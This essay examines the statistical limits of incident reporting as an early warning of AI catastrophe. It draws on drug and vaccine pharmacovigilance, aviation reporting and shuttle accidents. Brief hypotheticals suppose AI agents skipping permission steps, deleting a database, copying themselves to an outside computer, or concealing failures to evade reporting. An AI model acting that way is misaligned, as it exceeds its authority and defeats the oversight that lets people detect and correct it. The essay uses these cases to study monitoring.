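# Can incident reporting warn of AI catastrophe? The statistical limits

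## What incident reporting is meant to reveal, and the arithmetic of rare events

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of what went wrong with a technology, or nearly did, to find the cause and prevent a repeat. Airlines, drug makers, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades. Governments have begun to ask the same of companies that build general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and software agents that can do many kinds of tasks. One purpose is to fix faults that already hurt people. A more ambitious one is to learn from small failures which dangers are real before any of them leads to a catastrophe.

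Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as any event that caused harm or could have. The OECD separates actual harms ("AI incidents") from potential dangers ("AI hazards"). In the narrower usage, an incident is an event in which an AI system or another hazardous technology caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

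A precursor is an earlier event that shares part of the causal path to a catastrophe, whether or not anyone recognised it at the time. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an especially severe kind of precursor, "an almost complete progression of events" that stops one step short of an accident. If an AI agent tries to delete a company's customer database and fails only because its password has expired, that is a near miss, and the engineer who finds it will probably be alarmed. Nobody would call it a close call if the agent kept skipping a step where it should ask permission in a test folder that held nothing important, but that may also be a precursor of the deletion.

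Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, such as doses, flights, reactor-years or model queries. Ten reports from a thousand flights suggest a much less safe aircraft than ten from ten million, so a count of reports means little without the exposure.

### From an event to a warning

A precursor becomes a useful warning only if someone notices and reports it, an analyst recognises what it could lead to, and somebody with the power to change the system acts. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of an American project that compared several hazardous industries, includes cases in which different steps in this process failed.

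At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and the staff temporarily misread the signals it produced. They stopped the sequence in time, wrote the event up and learned from it, but told no one outside the plant. A year and a half later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators were confused in much the same way, and part of the reactor core melted. The space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 for a different reason. Insulating foam had broken off and struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures, and everybody concerned knew about the strikes. Because the shuttles kept coming home, engineers and managers gradually stopped treating the strikes as a danger, until one pierced Columbia's heat protection.

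That mistake reflected a real difficulty in interpreting precursors. One that ends harmlessly is evidence of danger, because part of the accident happened, but also of safety, because the rest did not. Two competent engineers can look at the same foam strike and revise their risk estimates in opposite directions. This difficulty is easy to miss after an accident, when everyone knows which reading was right.

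Breaks earlier in the chain are harder to study because an event that nobody notices leaves no record. Who can notice an event depends on the technology. Wei and Heim point out that knowledge of AI failures may be scattered among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users, and they suggest separate reporting channels for different groups. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation worker.

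### Why people who disagree about AI agree on reporting

Hardly anyone in AI policy opposes incident reporting, but people disagree about what governments should do while they have few reports. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), written by a group of academics and published on Stanford RegLab's site, argued that "highly committal" policy should wait for evidence that meets a high standard, since a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in *Science* by many of the same people, added that policy should also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up that work.

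Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* article, gives a fuller argument with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay lists reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and early warning systems among measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be. It argues that nobody can put a grounded probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so policy should aim to reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bad behaviour to appear early. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. If they are right, a reporting system should have many such failures to collect.

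California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on AI regulation in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state AI safety bill. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls adverse event reporting, the medical name for much the same practice, a "critical first step" toward using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. The main advantage of such reporting is that regulators need not list every possible harm in advance. They can define a reportable event by its result, such as injury or financial loss, and use the reports to learn what caused it. The report presents such a system as a complement to controlled trials and large studies, and it recommends starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms so that useful reports are not lost among trivial ones.

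That recommendation is in tension with the attraction, because new kinds of failure are the most likely to fall outside a tight definition. The National Academy of Engineering found the same problem in older industries and concluded that even a strict scheme may need a way to accept reports of events that look severe but fit no category.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also want more evidence, and incident reporting is the last of fifteen measures they propose for gathering it. But they oppose setting a high bar for evidence before regulating. The available evidence over-represents harms that are easy to measure and harms that have already happened, so a government that waits for it will neglect others. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have also successfully delayed regulation by demanding more proof. Casper and his colleagues distinguish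 rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as registration, documentation and reporting. Ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty quickly.

So the two camps would support much the same reporting law, but they disagree about what an absence of reports means. If a reporting system runs for two years and no one reports a certain kind of dangerous failure, has the danger shrunk? The answer depends partly on arithmetic.

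### How many reports to expect

The reporting fraction is the share of events of a given kind that reach the reporting system. With it, the expected number of reports is a simple product:

expected reports = exposure × failure probability × reporting fraction

The actual number will scatter around this figure. If failures are rare and independent of one another, the count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of receiving at least one report is

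1 − exp(−expected reports)

Suppose people give an AI agent one billion tasks, a particular failure occurs once in every ten million tasks, and 6% of those failures are reported. On average, there will be 100 failures and 6 reports, and the chance of receiving no reports is about one in 400. That chance rises quickly as the failure becomes rarer.

| Failure rate per task | Expected failures in one billion tasks | Expected reports at 6% | Chance of at least one report |
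|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

AI suits this method well in one respect, its volume of use. An agent that handles 100 million tasks a day reaches a billion in ten days, and no airline accumulates flights nearly that fast. The weak term is the reporting fraction, the share of failures that users both notice and report. If users notice a quarter of failures and report a quarter of those, the fraction is about 6%. Real fractions vary widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American regulator, while the California Report cites evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines.

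The fraction of failures that get reported also determines how many failures occur before the first report. At 6% the average is about 17, counting the reported one, whether the failure is common or extremely rare. This matters mainly when some of the failures are themselves catastrophic. If 6% of failures of some kind end in a report, 1% end in disaster, and the rest pass without harm or notice, a report comes before the first disaster about six times in seven. Halving the reporting fraction lowers that chance to three in four. Making the failure rarer delays both the report and the disaster but doesn't change the chance that the report comes first. Even these figures are optimistic, because a single report may not be enough to make somebody fix the problem.

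Analysts in drug safety often have the reverse problem of estimating risk from reports. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, give an invented example. Doctors prescribe a painkiller one million times, 4,900 of those treatments lead to bleeding in the gut, and the database receives 400 reports of it. Dividing reports by treatments gives a risk of 0.04%, but the true risk is 0.49%, about twelve times as high. The division gives only a lower limit on the risk, and how far the true risk exceeds it depends on the fraction of cases that are reported, which the analyst normally does not know.

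They also derive a ceiling on the true risk without using exposure data. In the example, the database holds 16,000 reports about the painkiller, and the 400 bleeding cases are 2.5% of them. That share must exceed the true risk if two conditions hold. Treatments must produce no more than one adverse episode each on average, and people must report bleeding at least as readily as they report side effects in general. Both are plausible for a serious harm from a short course of medicine. I expect the second condition not to hold for an AI failure that users do not regard as serious.

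### What a clean record can prove

If nothing has gone wrong in a long run of trials, how bad could the true failure rate still be? Call the probability of failure on each trial p and the number of trials n. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

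If each of n independent trials has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher failure rate would have made a record with no failures less than 5% likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this exact form for small medical trials. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n × p is about −ln(0.05), or 2.996. Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 3%.

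Casper and colleagues mention that the shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. With only nine trials, the exact formula is better, and it gives an upper bound of 28%, so those flights alone could not rule out a chance of loss above one in four per flight.

The best-known application concerns driverless cars. In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had by then covered 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the same rule,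 that record was compatible with a death rate some 200 times the human one.

275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. If the cars' death rate matched the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test the injury rate. This makes it tempting to measure small harms and infer large ones from them.

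Because failures can go unreported, the rule's upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 divided by the product of n and the fraction of failures that are reported. If a billion tasks produce no reports and every failure would have been reported, the failure rate is below about one in 330 million. If only 6% of failures would have been reported, the bound rises to one in 20 million. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example: if 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none has had a break-in, the city is probably safe, but it may not be if only 10% answer. When the reporting fraction is unknown, an absence of reports puts no firm limit on the failure rate.

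### When the warning is there but buried

Instead of waiting for users to complain, developers can run an automatic detector over records of what their systems did. This should raise the share of failures that someone notices. But the method is limited by the base rate, which is how common an event is before considering any warning sign.

Suppose ten of 100 million sessions with an AI system contain a true precursor, and a detector catches 99% of precursors and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions. It will find all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 100,000 ordinary sessions, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 will be real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Better sensitivity would barely change this ratio, because the detector already catches almost every precursor. For half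 the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in ten million.

The usual remedy is to run a second detector on the flagged sessions. If it is as accurate as the first, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the ten true ones, and a small team can read 110 transcripts in a day or two. But this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, and two models trained on similar data may well wrongly flag the same sessions.

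Health agencies have long faced this problem. Kegler (2005), in *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition*, notes that false positives often inflate the case counts of large electronic surveillance systems, and proposes checking a sample by hand and scaling the total down to correct for them. This works when the disease accounts for a reasonable share of the alarms. In the AI example, a hand-checked sample of 1,000 alarms would contain an average of 0.1 true precursors. The reviewers would most likely find none and might reasonably conclude that the detector was useless.

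Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that the American hospital software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and still swamped doctors with false alerts. Sepsis is far more common in hospitals than precursors to catastrophe are likely to be in AI logs.

Coincidence creates a base-rate problem for human reports too. Some people who take a new medicine would have fallen ill that week anyway. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes a standard check that calculates how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given how common the illness is and how many patients took the drug. It then repeats the calculation with the cases multiplied by up to ten to allow for unreported ones. A harm that only AI could cause may have no background rate, which makes even one credible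 report informative. Fraud, self-harm and server crashes often happen without AI, so the check would need their background rates.

### What the formulas take for granted

All of these calculations treat each use as an independent trial. Software failures often aren't independent, because one faulty update, or one trick that spreads among users, can cause many at once. If the 100 expected failures in the earlier example come in bursts of twenty, with five bursts expected, the average number of reports is still 6. But the chance of receiving none rises from about 0.25% to about 3%, because the reports now depend on a few bursts instead of many separate failures. A clean record is also weaker evidence when uses aren't independent, since a million runs of one company's invoice routine amount to far fewer than a million separate tests.

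They also assume that someone can recognise a failure when it happens. A crash is easy to recognise, but subtly wrong advice may go unnoticed, and a system that concealed its failures would push the reporting fraction toward zero. If that fraction reached zero, no amount of exposure would produce a report.

AI most visibly strains the assumption that the system stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list about system safety, Jones (2025) quoted a message in which Lorenzo Strigini agreed with the RAND conclusion and said it depends on "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A car design may stay on the road for years, but AI developers often replace their models while customers keep finding new uses for them, so the system and its use both change at the same time.

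The bound weakens if each version of a model is judged on its own record. A billion tasks without a report, at a reporting fraction of 6%, bounded the failure rate at one in 20 million. If four successive versions shared those tasks equally, the newest has a record of only 250 million tasks, and its bound is one in 5 million. A fifth version has no record on the day it is released, so the rule of three gives no bound. Its developer can reply that the new model closely resembles the old ones, and this may be true, but the case for safety then depends on evidence of that resemblance, which has to come from something other than the count of tasks without a report.

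## Drug and vaccine side effects: one harm that reports caught and one they missed

Trials of a new medicine, like tests of a new AI model, can miss rare harms. Perhaps a few thousand people have taken the medicine by the time it goes on sale, which is too few to reveal a harm that affects one user in ten thousand. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. Much of it consists of spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells a national centre about a suspected harm without having to prove that the product caused it.

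In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects. Manufacturers must report any they learn of, while doctors and families may report voluntarily. Reports about other drugs go to a separate FDA database, and the World Health Organization's VigiBase pools reports from more than 100 countries.

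Each report describes someone who took a product and fell ill. The database doesn't count people who took it and stayed well, or who fell ill but didn't report it. Analysts therefore know how many reports arrived, but they often know none of the three terms in the formula that would explain the number. Still, fifteen reports were enough to stop the use of a vaccine in 1999. Five years later, a painkiller with a far larger risk left the market because of a clinical trial, and most of the reports came afterwards.

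### RotaShield: fewer reports than chance would produce

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe diarrhoea in young children. American regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 in the comparison group had developed intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next and blocks it. A difference this small could easily have been chance. But three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill about a week after a dose. The package insert therefore listed intussusception as a possible side effect and asked doctors to report it, and the people monitoring VAERS knew to look for it from the start.

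CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) describes each of the 15 reports received by 7 July 1999. Eight of the infants needed surgery, and all recovered.

Intussusception also happens without a vaccine, in about 51 of every 100,000 infants a year in New York. Doctors had given roughly 1.5 million doses of RotaShield. Counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years, in which about 15 cases would be expected even if the vaccine had no effect. Only 11 of the reports could be compared with that figure, because the other infants had fallen ill more than a week after a dose or received the vaccine too late to be in the dose count. The raw numbers therefore showed no excess.

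CDC's staff were still worried, partly because they knew that many cases never reach VAERS. If doctors had reported only half, 11 reports would mean 22 cases. The pattern was also odd, with 13 of the 15 infants falling ill after the first of the three doses and 12 within a week of a dose. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004), VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Many infants must have developed it by coincidence soon after one of those vaccines, but hardly anyone had thought it worth reporting.

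Both clues were weaker than they look in hindsight. The package insert had included a request for such reports, which would raise their number even if the vaccine were harmless. Doctors are also more likely to suspect a vaccine given three days ago than one given two months ago, which would make the reports cluster in the first week.

So CDC looked for evidence that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a health care provider with its own patient records, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was nearly six times the rate in unvaccinated infants of similar age. But this estimate was based on a single case, and the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Preliminary figures from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate, but they too were based on a handful of cases. CDC acknowledged that none of the three sources was conclusive,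 but on 16 July 1999 it recommended postponing the vaccine. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

Larger studies soon confirmed the suspicion. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found that vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children found that they were 30 times as likely. Over the whole course, the extra risk was one case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

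At a rate of one extra case per 10,000 infants, about one extra case would be expected in the original trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial that the makers of a successor, RotaTeq, designed around this problem. It enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites, and staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose. The initial plan was for 60,000 infants, among whom the designers expected only eight cases in the periods that counted. They aimed to rule out a tenfold increase in risk by the end of the trial.

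RotaTeq and a second new vaccine, Rotarix, both passed. Both turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception in some countries, roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016). This time the reports were harder to interpret. VAERS received 160 about RotaTeq in about its first 20 months, and they clustered in the first week after vaccination, but the overall rate was no higher than the background. Studies of hospital cases in Mexico, Brazil and Australia gave clearer evidence. Spontaneous reports had revealed a risk of one in 10,000, but when the risk was about a fifth of that, they were only enough to suggest a possible problem.

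Acting on the first warning also made some developing countries reluctant even to test the vaccine, because the United States had withdrawn it. Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 young children a year worldwide, and a vaccine could have saved far more lives in those countries than it endangered.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis makes the comparison with other vaccines systematic. It tests whether a product and a harm appear together in reports more often than the rest of the database would predict. The simplest version, the proportional reporting ratio, needs only a table with two rows and two columns. Here is one with invented numbers:

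| | Reports of bowel obstruction | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| All other vaccines | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |

Bowel obstruction makes up 1% of the reports about the new vaccine and 0.1% of the reports about the others:

proportional reporting ratio = (10 / 1,000) ÷ (99 / 99,000) = 10

Analysts usually add a test for chance and a minimum number of cases. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026), for example, counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. That statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. In the invented table it is about 66, so the new vaccine would stand out clearly.

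The calculation doesn't require a count of doses, and it can work despite heavy underreporting. If only 6% of all side effects reach the database, both rows shrink in the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. The ratio becomes misleading when people report one harm, or one product, more readily than another. A similar but more elaborate test, applied retrospectively to the VAERS data, flags RotaShield as of February 1999, when there were only four reports of intussusception.

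But the ratio can miss a common harm. Suppose heart attacks make up 2% of reports about all other drugs and 3% of those about a new painkiller. The ratio is then 1.5, below the usual threshold, even if the painkiller is causing thousands of heart attacks.

### Rofecoxib: a larger risk that looked ordinary

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. It came on the market in 1999, and more than 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. In the trial that ended its sale, rofecoxib caused about 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. That is about 160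 times the extra risk from RotaShield. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply the rofecoxib figure by the number of users to suggest 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This is probably too high, since the trial tested long-term use and many people took the drug only when they were in pain.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, worked out what an analyst of VigiBase would have seen each quarter. The first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. Their measure of disproportionality, which discounts high ratios based on few reports, passed its threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market.

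Those dates may make the reports look worse than they were. The study's listed search terms include "acute myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction", the ordinary medical name for a heart attack, so the study may have missed earlier reports. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* (Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, 2017) found that heart attacks and strokes accounted for a large share of the rofecoxib reports in the FDA's database from 1999 onward. American doctors, at least, seem to have reported some of these heart attacks and strokes in time, but their reports did not get the drug withdrawn.

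Part of the reason is that a doctor could learn little from a single rofecoxib case. In the week of highest risk, RotaShield made intussusception about 30 times as likely, so a doctor who blamed the vaccine for a vaccinated infant's case would have been right about 29 times in 30. The British patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure after starting rofecoxib were 74 years old on average, and more than 40% already had some form of cardiovascular disease. That study's estimates of the increase in risk range from 18% to 83%, so between 15 and 45 of every 100 such events during treatment would have been due to the drug, but a doctor could not tell which ones.

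The first clear evidence came from a clinical trial, VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. Its results reached the FDA in June 2000. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Because the trial compared the two drugs only with each other, it could not show whether rofecoxib was damaging hearts or naproxen was protecting them. As with the foam strikes on the space shuttle, the people in charge saw the warning but misread it, and the reassuring explanation, that naproxen was protective, prevailed at first. A warning was added to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, but another trial, APPROVe, did not find a higher risk than with a placebo until September 2004.

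Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk could have been confirmed sooner. They used the records of British general practitioners, which contain each patient's prescriptions and illnesses and do not depend on anyone suspecting a drug. With the case-crossover method, they compared patients' rofecoxib use in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier three-month periods. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a family history of heart disease. This method detected the risk using only the first two years of data, while a more conventional comparison of 3,218 patients with 10,745 similar rofecoxib users needed three years.

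The two-year result needs some caution because rofecoxib was new, and its use was probably rising in those first two years. When prescriptions of a drug are rising, patients are more likely to be on it in a later period than in an earlier one, which makes the drug look more dangerous in a case-crossover study. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study by Abbasi, Lund, Hallas and Pottegård (2025), which found the risk in 1.5 years with one method and 3.5 with another. Patadia and colleagues found it in European records from as early as the third quarter of 2000, though they did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. In practice, the data would also have arrived six months to a year late.

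All of these researchers knew which drug and which harm to test. A system that screened thousands of drug-harm pairs at once would have raised many false alarms alongside the true one. Two years after the British launch would also have been May 2001, nearly a year after the FDA received the VIGOR results. A trial had therefore already found the problem, though the records could have given regulators a reason to reject the comforting explanation.

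### Reports that follow the news

People eventually reported 2,422 heart attacks to VigiBase with rofecoxib as the suspected cause. Of these, 93% had happened before the drug was withdrawn, and most were probably real, but the reports came in after the risk was public, too late to warn anyone. The disproportionality score peaked at about 48 in 2006 and again in 2008, years after the withdrawal.

Lawsuits were one cause. Maciejewski and colleagues found that physicians filed most rofecoxib reports in the FDA's database until the VIGOR results were published in November 2000. Physicians then kept filing at a steady rate, while lawyers filed substantially more. Heart attack reports about celecoxib, a rival painkiller of the same type, were also associated with filings by lawyers. Heart failure reports about pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, surged while a chemically similar drug was under scrutiny.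 The association between pioglitazone and heart failure was absent in most other months, so the researchers judged that publicity had probably produced it.

This could easily happen to the invented painkiller, which had 1,000 reports, 30 of them of heart attacks, and a ratio of 1.5. If a law firm files 100 more heart attack reports on behalf of its clients, heart attacks make up 130 of 1,100 reports and the ratio rises to 5.9. The painkiller now looks dangerous, although its effect on patients has not changed.

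Publicity can also make a record more complete. VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield in early July 1999 and 112 by the end of the year. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (Zanardi, Haber and colleagues, 2001) reports that 60 of the 98 confirmed cases had begun within a week of a dose, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance. The raw count did not exceed the number expected by chance until several months after CDC had acted.

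Inconsistent drug names also distort the numbers. Each active ingredient in the FDA's database appears under 16 different names on average. Maciejewski and colleagues found four reports of sexual dysfunction under the name Prozac alone, and no significant signal. When they combined all 378 names for the same drug, they found 87 reports and a strong signal. Reports about an AI model would be scattered in the same way if it reached the public through dozens of differently branded apps.

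### How much goes unreported, and how anyone can tell

The standard estimate of how many side effects go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

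Estimates of how often a particular reaction is reported vary just as widely. VAERS captured 68% of the paralysis cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, according to earlier research cited in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020). Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite an Australian hospital where staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions. They also cite a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, where only 4% of 674 cases reached the national programme. Even a very conspicuous reaction can go mostly unreported. Some countries have no current estimate of their reporting rate, which *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* lists as one of its main limitations.

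In one survey that Aung and colleagues describe, doctors said they had not reported reactions because these were already well known (76%), too trivial (71%) or of uncertain cause (66%). They were most likely to report a serious and unfamiliar reaction to a new drug, which is encouraging for early warning. But uncertainty about the cause kept a heart attack on rofecoxib from looking like a side effect. Patients filed only 9% of reports in 2014, according to *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023). Many did not know that they could report or how to recognise a side effect.

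Counting events that nobody reported sounds impossible, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate. The method, capture–recapture, is the one biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it has marks. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. For two lists of cases, the formula is:

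estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) applied this method to RotaShield by matching VAERS reports with cases that two research studies had found independently. It identified 84 cases in 19 states, 35 of them in both sources, and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of all cases. These figures would fit, for example, 45 cases in VAERS and 74 in the studies. VAERS would then have received 35 of the studies' 74 cases, or 47%, and the estimated total would be 95, including 11 that neither source found.

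The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If researchers found most of their cases at the hospitals that reported diligently, the lists would overlap too much and the estimated reporting fraction would be too high. The estimate also excludes cases that neither source could detect.

The 47% must include reports that arrived after the suspension made the news, because 35 matches are more than twice the 15 reports VAERS held in early July. If the 112 reports at the end of the year were about half the true total, the first 15 were only about 6% of it. The figure is rough because a few of the infants in that total fell ill after early July, but it suggests that CDC caught the problem at roughly the reporting rate typical for drugs.

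### Which AI harms resemble which case

CDC said it caught the harm because the event was unusual, came soon after vaccination, and was frequent enough for its surveillance to detect. Under those conditions, a warning system can work even if few cases are reported, because a few reports stand out when almost none are expected. Problems that develop slowly or affect smaller groups are much harder to find. AI harms also differ in how unusual they are, how soon they appear, and how often they occur.

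| AI harm | Distinctive? | Soon after use? | Rare otherwise? | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database | Yes, if the logs identify the agent | Yes | Fairly | Staff or an older model doing the same work |
| A chatbot worsens a user's suicidal thoughts | Rarely | Often not | No | Similar people who received the model later |
| Insecure AI-written code lets in a thief | No | Often not | No | Human-written code of similar age and purpose |
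| An agent copies itself to an outside computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed |

The deleted database is the closest match to RotaShield. The company notices within hours and can trace the deletion to the agent through its logs, so a few similar reports about one model would be some evidence of a problem with it. A self-copying agent would be even more distinctive, so one credible report could be enough. But if the copy did no damage, no customer would have a harm to report, and the report would have to come from someone who happened to be watching.

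Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot looks more like the rofecoxib case. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 50,000 deaths a year that the chatbot didn't cause. If it raised the risk by 18%, the lowest estimate for rofecoxib, it would cause 9,000 more, which would be hard to detect by counting reports. Unlike doctors investigating a drug, investigators can read a transcript, and in some cases it will show the chatbot encouraging suicide. But a transcript can't show whether the user would have died without the conversation, and news coverage of one case will bring in reports of others, as it did with rofecoxib.

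Researchers need a comparison group to measure an effect of that size. A database of AI incidents could provide one through disproportionality analysis, which would compare each model's reports with those of the other models. This would expose a fault that only one model had, but it would miss a fault that every leading model shared. If two models differed, it might be unclear whether one was unusually harmful or the other unusually safe, as with rofecoxib and naproxen.

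Developers can do better by running what amounts to a trial with millions of participants, which drug makers can seldom afford. They can release a new model to a randomly chosen share of users first and compare them with the rest. But a developer sees only what happens inside its own product. The British study of rofecoxib was possible because each patient's prescriptions and illnesses were in the same file. With a chatbot, the conversations are on the company's servers, while deaths and hospital admissions are in public and medical records. To repeat that study for AI, somebody would have to match the two person by person, which would raise privacy problems.

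## Aviation near-miss reports and the 2025 collision over Washington

Aviation analysts, unlike those in drug safety, usually know the exposure because almost every flight is recorded. But records of what went wrong are scattered among airlines, regulators and the armed forces. Twice near Washington, about fifty years apart, people recognised and reported a danger, but the warning did not prevent a crash.

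On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport through cloud and turbulence. Its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the route where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had just set up an anonymous reporting scheme, which its pilots used to describe the ambiguous chart. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), United then warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no established way to pass the warning to other airlines. Linda Connell, who later directed the reporting system that grew out of the crash, recalls in *Secret is safe*, an article from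 the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. Unlike the staff at Davis-Besse, who had kept the lesson of their stuck valve inside the plant, United told the regulator, but this did not prevent the crash.

### A reporting system that pilots would use

The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. It received no reports in its first six months because pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The pilots' union argued that somebody else should receive the reports, and the FAA turned to NASA, which had experts on human error and no power to punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

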